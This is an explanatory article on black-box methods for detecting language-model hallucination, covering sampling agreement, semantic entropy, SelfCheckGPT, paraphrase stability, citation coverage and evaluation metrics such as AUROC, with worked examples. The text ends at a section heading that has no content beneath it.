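# Black-box signals of language model hallucination: sampling agreement, paraphrase stability and citation coverage

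## What the three signals measure

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It picks each token according to how likely it is to follow the text so far, and nothing in that procedure checks whether a statement is true. A model can therefore give a wrong date, or describe a court case that never took place, as fluently as it states facts. Researchers call this hallucination. Most users have only the text to go on, so researchers have looked for warning signs that require nothing else. Three such signs are whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, and whether any source supports it.

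### False, unsupported, or both

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is output that a model states as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the available evidence. Output is unsupported if no supplied or cited source backs it, though it may well be true.

Suppose a visitor pastes a museum's leaflet into a chat window and asks for help with planning a trip. The leaflet is a year old. The model's reply contains four statements:

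| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the leaflet** | "The museum opens at 10." The leaflet gives this hour, and it still holds. | "An adult ticket costs €12." The leaflet gives this price, but the museum has since raised it to €14. |
| **Not supported by the leaflet** | "There is a café on the second floor." There is, though the leaflet does not mention it. | "Children get in free." The leaflet has nothing on children, who in fact pay €5. |

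By the broad definition, everything except the opening hour is a hallucination. Researchers usually count less. Those who check replies against the leaflet count the bottom row, while those with an up-to-date answer key count the right-hand column. Only the claim about children is in both counts.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, ran tests of both sorts. One used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked every passage that conflicts with the supplied text or goes beyond it. By that standard, the café would count as a hallucination but the ticket price would not. Another used PreciseWikiQA, where a model answers short questions from memory and a second model marks a reply as an error only if it doesn't match a reference answer drawn from Wikipedia.

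Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination more narrowly in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests. They judge output only against the model's training data and the user's input, and treat correctness about the world as a separate problem, which they call factuality. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris Games that answer is false, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. If the model answers Paris, they count that as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

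*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "procedural hallucination" as a response in which every statement is true but the model reached it by luck, through faulty reasoning or without any basis in its training data. The idea is sensible but hard to apply to a commercial model, because outsiders cannot inspect its training data.

### How researchers divide hallucinations into kinds

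*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the disagreement. The term first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even if the passage was correct. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the meaning drifted towards fluent text that is factually wrong.

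The division of hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic comes from older work. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says the regulator rejected it, the hallucination is intrinsic because the output contradicts its input. A claim that "the Parisian Tiger" was hunted to extinction in 1885 is extrinsic because the animal is invented and no input supports or refutes the claim. The meaning of "extrinsic" has changed, however. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), it covers additions that can't be verified from the source, which are often accurate. Bang and colleagues use it for output that is inconsistent with the training data.

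An alternative classification separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied or asked for. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses this classification and further divides factuality hallucinations by whether a credible source exists to check the claim against.

Liu and colleagues argue that all these schemes share one structure. Each assumes a reference that settles what is true, a view of how much of that reference the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. In their example, a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination, while someone who studies general question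 answering would not. Neither is mistaken, because they use different references. A reported "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the researcher names its reference.

In the most recent proposal, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, because a reply of "I don't know" at least warns the reader. To classify these errors, they ask each question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, meaning that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. If every variant fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels depend on how many variants they try, since one more paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the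 reverse. The labels settle at about ten paraphrases.

Kim and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. Of the wrong answers, 62% were semantic illusions and 36% confabulations. When they added an instruction inviting the model to admit ignorance, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Much of the apparent confident invention therefore came from prompts that didn't invite the model to express doubt.

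The same group audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting it as a different task from measuring uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors who answered the group's survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

### What a user outside the model can see

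As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and computes many intermediate numbers called hidden states. Methods that read either of these need white-box access. A black-box signal is a score computed from the model's returned text, sometimes with the help of outside texts or tools, but without the model's token probabilities or hidden states. This restriction applies only to the model under examination, so an evaluator may still use a second, fully open model to compare its answers.

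A person with black-box access to a model sees only its final response. They can send the same prompt again, reword it, open the sources that the answer cites, and pass any of this text to another program. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this setting as increasingly common in real applications.

Commercial terms encourage the use of black-box signals. For a long time, developers could ask some providers for log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. People using a chat window never had access to them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove such requests whenever the model's reasoning mode is on. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, or GPT-6.1 Sol, so even paying developers can't get token probabilities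 from those two. It can be turned off in cheaper models in the family.

The same instruction covers temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores this setting. This matters for any method that relies on repeated sampling, because the user can still ask ten times but has to accept whatever variation the provider has built in.

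### Three questions, none of them about truth

Sampling agreement is how closely several of a model's answers to the same prompt agree in meaning. One of many ways to quantify it is semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

Paraphrase stability measures how much the answer stays the same when the user rewords the question without changing its meaning. A low value means the answer depends on the wording, which shouldn't happen with a factual question.

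Citation coverage is the share of an answer that a reader can trace to a source. Automated versions generally check whether the source entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the source text is. Coverage is the only one of the three signals that uses anything outside the model, but the source may itself be wrong.

The ticket price in the museum example shows that the three signals don't measure whether an answer is true. The model took €12 from the leaflet. It will very likely give the same answer if asked ten times, rewording the question doesn't change the answer, and the leaflet supports it. All three signals are at their maximum, but the ticket actually costs €2 more. The café is the reverse case on at least one signal, because it exists but the claim about it has zero citation coverage.

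The case for using these signals rests on two assumptions, which are reasonable but can fail. The first, behind sampling agreement and paraphrase stability, is that a model that met a fact many times in training should return the same fact each time, while a model that is guessing has many plausible answers to choose from, so its answers should vary. The second, behind citation coverage, is that sources are right more often than unaided models.

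How well sampling agreement detects hallucination depends heavily on the task. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores, some black-box and some white-box, on four tasks and three open models. On short factual questions, most of the scores separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well or better. On RAGTruth, where the task is to detect answers that depart from a supplied text, they performed much closer to chance. The black-box scores that measure contradictions between sampled answers were likewise useful for short answers and long factual texts but weaker on faithfulness to a document. This is expected, because a model can misread a passage the same way every time. Scores that ranked high on one dataset also did not reliably rank high on another. For a given model, the rank correlation between datasets averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order and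 0 no relation. The three models were small and date from 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

Kim and colleagues examined seven uncertainty-based detectors, several of which read the model's internals. When the models were free to admit ignorance, the detectors missed on average half of the confabulations that remained, compared with 36% of the semantic illusions, although individual detectors differed widely. A confabulating model may give a different wrong answer at each attempt, which an agreement score can detect, but the error is harder to catch if the model settles on one wrong answer.

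### From a score to a decision

To act on a signal, a system compares a risk score with a threshold and treats the answer as suspect if the score is above it. For example, if seven of ten sampled answers agree, the risk score can be the remaining share, 0.3. The answer is then suspect at a threshold of 0.25 but passes at 0.4. The system may send a suspect answer to a person, start a search for evidence, or abstain, which means withholding the answer because the score indicates too little support. Abstention is the system's decision, unlike a reply of "I don't know" from the model itself.

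The answer rate is the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining. A strict threshold lowers it. Any system can get a very low error rate by answering almost no questions, so an error rate means little without the answer rate.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

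A signal can reach a respectable AUROC by measuring something as shallow as response length. On RAGTruth responses by Llama 2 13B, Agnimo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.75 by counting tokens, which beat every uncertainty score they tried on that model. Longer responses had more room for an error, and among responses of similar length the token count did little better than chance.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. About 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence value would ruin good calibration without changing the AUROC. Agreement among seven of ten samples therefore does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of being right, and only a test on questions with known answers can show whether it does.

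For abstention there is a more direct measure, the prediction–rejection ratio. The tester withholds the riskiest answers first and plots the average quality of those that remain, from no rejection at all to complete rejection. The ratio is

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $A$ is the area under such a curve: for the score under test, for rejection at random, and for a perfect ordering that discards the worst answers first. A value of 1 means that the score does as well as perfect knowledge would, 0 means that it does no better than chance, and a negative value means that the user would be better off drawing lots.

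### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

None of these measures gives the chance that a particular flagged answer is a hallucination. That also depends on the base rate, the share of hallucinations among all answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are hallucinated, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 20% of the good answers. It would flag 40 hallucinations and 190 good answers, so only about 17% of the flagged answers would be hallucinations.

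| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 flags, 40 (about 17%) are correct and the rest are false alarms. The detector has an AUROC of 0.80, assuming it outputs only "flag" or "no flag".

The detector still does better than flagging at random, which would be right 5% of the time. If the system abstains on every flagged answer, 10 of the 770 answers it still gives are hallucinated, so the error rate drops from 5% to 1.3%. However, it then answers only 77% of questions and withholds nearly five good answers for each bad one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. A pharmacist checking doses might accept it, but someone asking for film recommendations would turn the detector off.

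A detector's precision depends on how often the model hallucinates. Agnimo and colleagues found that 27% of Llama 2 13B's responses on RAGTruth contained a hallucination in the shortest fifth of responses, and 85% in the longest fifth. If the detector still flagged 80% of responses with hallucinations and 20% of those without in both groups, about 60% of its flags would be right among the short responses and 96% among the long ones. Real detectors' rates are less steady, but the difference in base rates alone is enough to make a detector look far more precise on a benchmark with many errors than it will in a service where the model is usually right.

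## How sampling agreement is computed

To measure sampling agreement, a program sends the same prompt to a model several times, works out which answers mean the same thing, and computes a score from how much they agree. A careless choice at any step can make the score indicate high agreement when the model is guessing, or low agreement when it has learned the answer.

### Drawing the answers

The prompt must stay the same for every sample, including any hidden instructions that an application adds. Each answer must also come from a new conversation. If the program asked ten times in one chat, the model would receive its earlier answers as input and might repeat them.

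The answers can differ only if the model picks its tokens partly at random. Before writing a token, the model computes a score $z_i$ for each candidate $i$, and the temperature $T$ determines how these scores turn into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the top candidate, which gets all of it as $T$ approaches zero. Suppose a model is asked when a small-town theatre opened, and at a temperature of 1 it gives 51% to 1911 and 49% to 1913. Samples at that temperature would split almost evenly, revealing the model's uncertainty. At temperature zero it would answer 1911 every time, and ten matching answers would look like certainty even though 1911 was only slightly more probable than 1913.

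Sampling temperature can also be too high. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) tested several temperatures on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate, and the agreement score separated right answers from wrong ones best at 0.5. That value worked best for one family of older open models and isn't a general rule. The temperature setting has no effect on some commercial models.

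### Deciding which answers mean the same

Checking whether responses agree is easy when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, because a program can extract it from each response and compare the characters. Free text is harder because different strings can have the same meaning. A program that counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers will report disagreement where there is none.

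Kuhn and colleagues use two-way entailment, now the usual method, which groups two answers together if each entails the other. The program puts the question in front of both answers, since "Paris" alone isn't a claim. A classifier then labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the program repeats the test in the other direction. It adds each new answer to the first group whose representative it matches, or starts a new group if none match. Ten answers therefore need at most 45 pairs of tests and usually far fewer.

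Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 model answers by hand to check the classifier. It judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage. The shortcut of comparing each answer with just one member of a group assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This is true of meaning, but the classifier's judgments may not follow the rule because it makes mistakes, so the order of the answers can occasionally change the groups.

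Two-way entailment can also be too strict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer was "1998" and two were "1 October 1998". Because the year doesn't entail the full date, the program put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer. The same distinction might be essential for a question about a contract deadline.

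### Turning groups into a score

Suppose the program asks about the theatre ten times. Six answers give 1911, three give 1913 and one gives 1921. The simplest score is the vote share, the fraction of answers in the largest group:

$$v = \max_j \frac{c_j}{K}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of answers in group $j$ and $K$ is the total number of answers, so the vote share is 0.6. Vote share comes from self-consistency, a method Wang and colleagues introduced for multi-step reasoning problems. The model works through the problem several times, and the program returns the most common final answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) cites the method as improving results on complex reasoning tasks. Self-consistency is meant to choose an answer, but the vote share of the most common answer also measures agreement.

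Semantic entropy takes the smaller groups into account as well. Farquhar and colleagues' discrete version needs only the counts:

$$H = -\sum_j \frac{c_j}{K} \ln \frac{c_j}{K}$$

For the theatre, the entropy is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1)$, or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). It is zero when all the answers agree and, with ten answers, reaches its maximum of 2.30 when no two agree.

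Kuhn and colleagues' original version of semantic entropy adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled answers in each group, so it isn't a black-box signal. In their example, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when each string counts separately and 0.33 when the two Paris answers are grouped.

A third option is to skip the groups and compare the answers in pairs. The comparisons form a graph in which each answer is a point and the line between two answers has a weight from 0 to 1 for their similarity. The average weight over all the lines gives a score for the question, and the average over one answer's lines gives a score for that answer. Unlike grouping, which forces a yes-or-no decision, this method can use partial similarity. In the theatre example, if the weights are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, 18 of the 45 pairs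 match and the score is 0.40.

| Sizes of the groups among ten answers | Vote share | Entropy (nats) | Share of matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 |

The vote share can't tell the three middle rows apart, while the other two scores register how widely the minority answers scatter.

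Vote share and entropy describe the whole set of answers, but a user may need to know how many answers agree with the one on screen. If that answer is the lone 1921, only one answer in ten matches it, yet the vote share is still 0.6 and the entropy 0.90. An application that displays one answer and samples others in the background should check how many of them agree with the displayed one.

The number of groups alone helps predict whether the model's answer is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. On TriviaQA, the answers fell into an average of 3.89 groups when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The count had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the count had an AUROC of 0.66 and semantic entropy had 0.77.

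### SelfCheckGPT: checking a passage sentence by sentence

Two biographies of the same person almost never match in full, so longer texts need another approach. Manakul and colleagues take the passage the user received, sample $N$ more passages with the same prompt, and compare each sentence of the original with all of them. A sentence that the other passages don't support gets a high score, which marks it as a likely hallucination. They tried five comparison methods.

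The cheapest counts words. A program estimates how common each word is in the samples and the original passage taken together, then scores a sentence by its least likely word. *SelfCheckGPT* also tests longer word sequences, called n-grams, but single words worked best. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a related framework, gives an explicit formula for the estimate:

$$\hat{p}(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{\text{total tokens} + k|V|}$$

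$|V|$ is the number of distinct tokens, and the constant $k$, set to 1, keeps every probability above zero. Suppose the passages contain 4,000 tokens in all, 800 of them distinct. A place name that appears only in the original passage gets a probability of 2/4,800 and a score ($-\ln \hat{p}$) of 7.8. A name that appears once in the original and once in each of 20 samples gets 22/4,800 and a score of 5.4. Because the method counts tokens without regard to meaning, an unusual synonym scores as high as an invented town.

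The question-answering variant generates multiple-choice questions about a sentence. A second model answers each question from the original passage and then from each sample. The basic score is the share of samples that lead to a different answer, and the full version also accounts for questions that the model can't answer from a given text.

The entailment variant uses a classifier to compare the sentence with each sample. The classifier produces a raw score for entailment, $z_e$, and one for contradiction, $z_c$, and the sentence's hallucination score is

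$$S_{\text{NLI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{e^{z_c^{(n)}}}{e^{z_e^{(n)}} + e^{z_c^{(n)}}}$$

The formula leaves out the classifier's third label, neutral. If a sample doesn't mention the subject of the sentence, the result depends on the ratio of two scores that may both be low.

The prompting variant uses a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence. An answer of "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average over the samples. The remaining variant uses BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, to find the most similar sentence in each sample.

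To test these variants, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about subjects from WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. They chose subjects from the longest fifth of the articles to avoid very obscure people. For each subject, GPT-3 wrote the original passage at temperature 0 and 20 comparison samples at temperature 1. Annotators labeled the 1,908 sentences of the original passages for accuracy and found errors in 73%. The experiment therefore tested whether agreement can reveal false statements.

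The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR depends on the share of sentences that are false, and random guessing scores 73 out of 100 here.

| Method | AUC-PR for false sentences | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
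|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | – |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 0.61 |
| Least likely word | 85.6 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (least likely token) | 87.5 | 0.58 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 0.78 |

Entailment and prompting beat the model's own token probabilities, even though both methods use only text. The three simpler variants didn't beat the token probabilities at finding false sentences, but they matched or exceeded them at ranking whole passages. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article, the correlation for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86 with prompting.

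### The semantic entropy study in *Nature*

A year later Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on a wider range of questions. They used six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They drew ten roughly sentence-length answers to each question from each model, then measured how well the entropy predicted a wrong answer for each of the 30 pairs of model and dataset.

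Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which doesn't group answers by meaning, so grouping accounted for a large part of the success. A classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on the models' hidden states reached 0.687. P(True), a method that shows the model several of its own answers and measures the probability that it calls the main one true, reached 0.698. The discrete version of semantic entropy, which needs only text, performed about as well as the full version. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

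Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use the term differently, for confident errors that survive every rewording. Farquhar and colleagues' test counted every wrong answer, including those a model repeats because it learned them from bad data, so they describe 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is fair for their purpose, but for a user who wants to avoid errors of every kind, 0.790 is the estimate itself rather than a lower bound.

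Providers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the results are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how many errors each would catch in a current system.

### How many answers are enough

A small sample can easily make a model look more consistent than it is. If a model gives a particular answer with probability 0.7, the chance that $K$ samples all give that answer is $0.7^K$. A rule of accepting an answer only when all the samples agree would therefore accept this one 34% of the time with three samples, but only 3% of the time with ten.

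| Number of samples | Chance that all give the 70% answer | Typical error in its measured share (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.10 |

Even ten samples are imprecise, since an answer that the model gives 70% of the time will get five votes or fewer in 15% of such draws. Entropy estimates are also too low on average, because small samples miss rare answers. If the true probabilities in the theatre example were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy would be 0.90 nats, but the average estimate would be 0.53 from three samples and 0.78 from ten. Entropies from different sample sizes are therefore not comparable, and a threshold chosen for ten samples will be too lenient for three.

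Experiments nonetheless show only small gains beyond the first few samples. In the SelfCheckGPT test, cutting the samples from 20 to four lowered the prompting variant's correlation with human scores only from 0.78 to 0.76. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* that going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, while samples beyond the fifth typically added less than 0.01. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, because an AUROC summarises the ranking of thousands of claims and can level off while the score of any single claim is still imprecise. Five samples may be enough to find the most doubtful tenth of a large collection, but they are a weak basis for judging one answer.

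Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, get more out of each sample. The discrete formula takes the observed shares as the model's true probabilities, so a single answer always has zero entropy. Their Bayesian method instead considers all the probabilities that could have produced the observed counts. It starts from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about proportions, which in effect adds $\alpha$ imaginary answers to each possible group. With $M$ possible meanings, the expected entropy is

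$$E[H] = \psi(1 + M\alpha + K) - \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{M\alpha + K}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large values. To take a simple case, let $M$ be 3 and $\alpha$ be 1. Three identical answers then give an expected entropy of 0.73 nats, and ten identical answers give 0.47. The discrete formula would give zero both times, although ten matching answers are much better evidence than three.

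In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues estimate it from a small set of training questions. Their method also measures how uncertain its own estimate is and draws more answers until that uncertainty is small enough, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones. The method matched the AUROC of Farquhar and colleagues' approach with 41% fewer samples on average.

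The 41% saving comes from the full method, which also uses the probability of each sampled answer, so a user with only text may not save that much. These probabilities help because a meaning must be at least as probable as the distinct answers that express it combined. Ciosek and colleagues call this information key to their good results, though the formula above works without it.

### Long answers, claim by claim

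A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and a single score can't show which are doubtful. Checking each sentence helps, but a sentence can mix true and false claims. Researchers therefore use a language model to split the answer into separate claims and measure agreement on each.

Farquhar and colleagues measured sampling agreement on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but no extensive coverage elsewhere online. They extracted 150 claims and labelled each true or false by hand. A model then turned each claim into questions that the claim would answer. They used questions because GPT-4, if asked to rewrite a sentence, might describe the person's family where the original described a career. GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the discrete semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions.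 This score gave a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

Bouchard and colleagues compared this approach with a simpler one that needs no questions. It checks each claim $s$ against complete alternative answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to the original prompt:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{entail}}(y_j, s)$$

Here $p_{\text{entail}}(y_j, s)$ is a classifier's probability that answer $y_j$ entails the claim $s$. The score is roughly the share of alternative answers that contain the claim, and a high value means high confidence. Another tested version uses a graph of the claims from all the answers, in which a line connects each claim to every answer that entails it. A well-connected claim gets a high score.

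Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote long answers to 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model also produced ten alternative answers. A language model graded every claim and sentence against the relevant Wikipedia article. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models and the approximate number of extra model calls needed for one answer with 25 claims.

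| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against whole answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Claims in a graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Claims turned into questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |
| Sentences against whole answers | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 | 10 |

The simple comparison was the best method or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset, and it used about a third as many model calls as the graph. The plain entailment probability also did better every time than a version that leaves out the neutral label, as SelfCheckGPT's formula does. This is probably because the plain score drops when an alternative answer omits a claim. Models tend to repeat facts they have learned well, so an omission is weak evidence against the claim.

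Turning claims into questions took a lot of computation and was ineffective. Bouchard and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, so the model can vary its answer without making a mistake. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" already contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with units that combined several small claims, which suggests that the problem is splitting text very finely, rather than using questions.

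An application can use the claim scores to delete doubtful claims from an answer and have a model rewrite the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. But the shortened text also looks more confident and gives the reader no hint of what is missing. Their software therefore also returns the original answer and the score of every claim.

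On the biographies, the entailment scores differed from the observed share of correct claims by 10 to 15 percentage points on average, so the scores can't be read as probabilities. For the science and geography prompts, Bouchard and colleagues chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, so those results may not carry over to obscure subjects.

*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) splits text into even more regular units. A language model rewrites a passage as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). In the simplest version, a fact's hallucination score is the share of samples whose own triples don't include it. A fact that appears in 14 of 20 samples scores 0.3. Exact matching misses rephrased facts, so another version has a language model judge whether each sample's text supports the triple.

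On the GPT-3 passages that Manakul and colleagues used, scoring individual facts did not improve the detection of false sentences. The best version of FactSelfCheck had an AUC-PR of 92.5, slightly below the 93.6 of SelfCheckGPT with the same language model as judge. For individual facts, FactSelfCheck scored 93.4 and SelfCheckGPT scored 86.2. That comparison gives FactSelfCheck an advantage, because SelfCheckGPT only scores sentences and each fact was given the score of its sentence. The labels for the facts also came from GPT-4o rather than human annotators.

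The finer scores proved more useful for repairing text. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the passages from memory. Without hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual, compared with 25% when GPT-4o had a list of suspicious sentences and 31% when it had a list of suspicious facts. They had chosen the thresholds for both lists on the same passages, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. Even with the list of facts, 64% of the sentences were still false, because GPT-4o had no source for the right answers.

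## When samples agree on a wrong answer or disagree on a right one

Sampling agreement can reveal errors only if a model's right answers resemble its other samples more than its wrong answers do. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025), Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues call this the consistency hypothesis. It holds on average in every dataset they tried, but the exceptions include some of the errors users most want to catch.

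### The consistency hypothesis

Xiao and colleagues state the hypothesis in three ways:

- **Sim-Correct:** a right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
- **Sim-Separate:** right answers are more similar to one another than wrong answers are to one another.
- **Sim-Any:** a right answer is more similar to all the other samples, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

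The ten answers about the theatre's opening (six for 1911, three for 1913 and one for 1921) show how much depends on the wording. In the table, a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0. Each cell gives the average similarity for right answers, then for wrong ones.

| | If 1911 is right | If 1913 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | 1.00 and 0 | 1.00 and 0 |
| Sim-Separate | 1.00 and 0.50 | 1.00 and 0.71 |
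| Sim-Any | 0.56 and 0.17 | 0.22 and 0.48 |

Sim-Correct and Sim-Separate hold whichever year is right, but using them requires first sorting the answers into right and wrong. Detectors rely on Sim-Any, which needs no sorting but fails in this example if the most common answer is wrong.

Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on eight datasets: three of questions, two of news articles to summarise, and three of requests to translate into SQL, a database query language. Open models wrote 30 answers to each item, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. The main measure of similarity was the Jaccard coefficient, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in both. All three statements held on average on every dataset, with the widest gap for Sim-Correct.

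An average over thousands of questions can hide many exceptions, so Xiao and colleagues split each dataset into random groups and ran a significance test on each group. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, groups had to contain more than five questions each before 60% of them passed the test for Sim-Any. Small groups contain less data, so a failed test doesn't prove an exception, but the result is far from a guarantee for any single question.

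The hypothesis was still useful for ranking answers. Scoring each answer by its average similarity to the others gave an AUROC of 0.82 on CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on Spider, one of the SQL datasets, compared with 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 for the model's average token probability. A weakness of the evaluation is that, for questions and summaries, it also used word overlap with a reference to decide which answers were right. The SQL results avoid this problem because an answer was right if the query returned the right data.

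The hypothesis had weaker support in an SQL model with extra training on the task than in one that saw only a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that wrong answers vary less after such training, but the two were different models, so the training may not be the cause.

### Errors that every sample repeats

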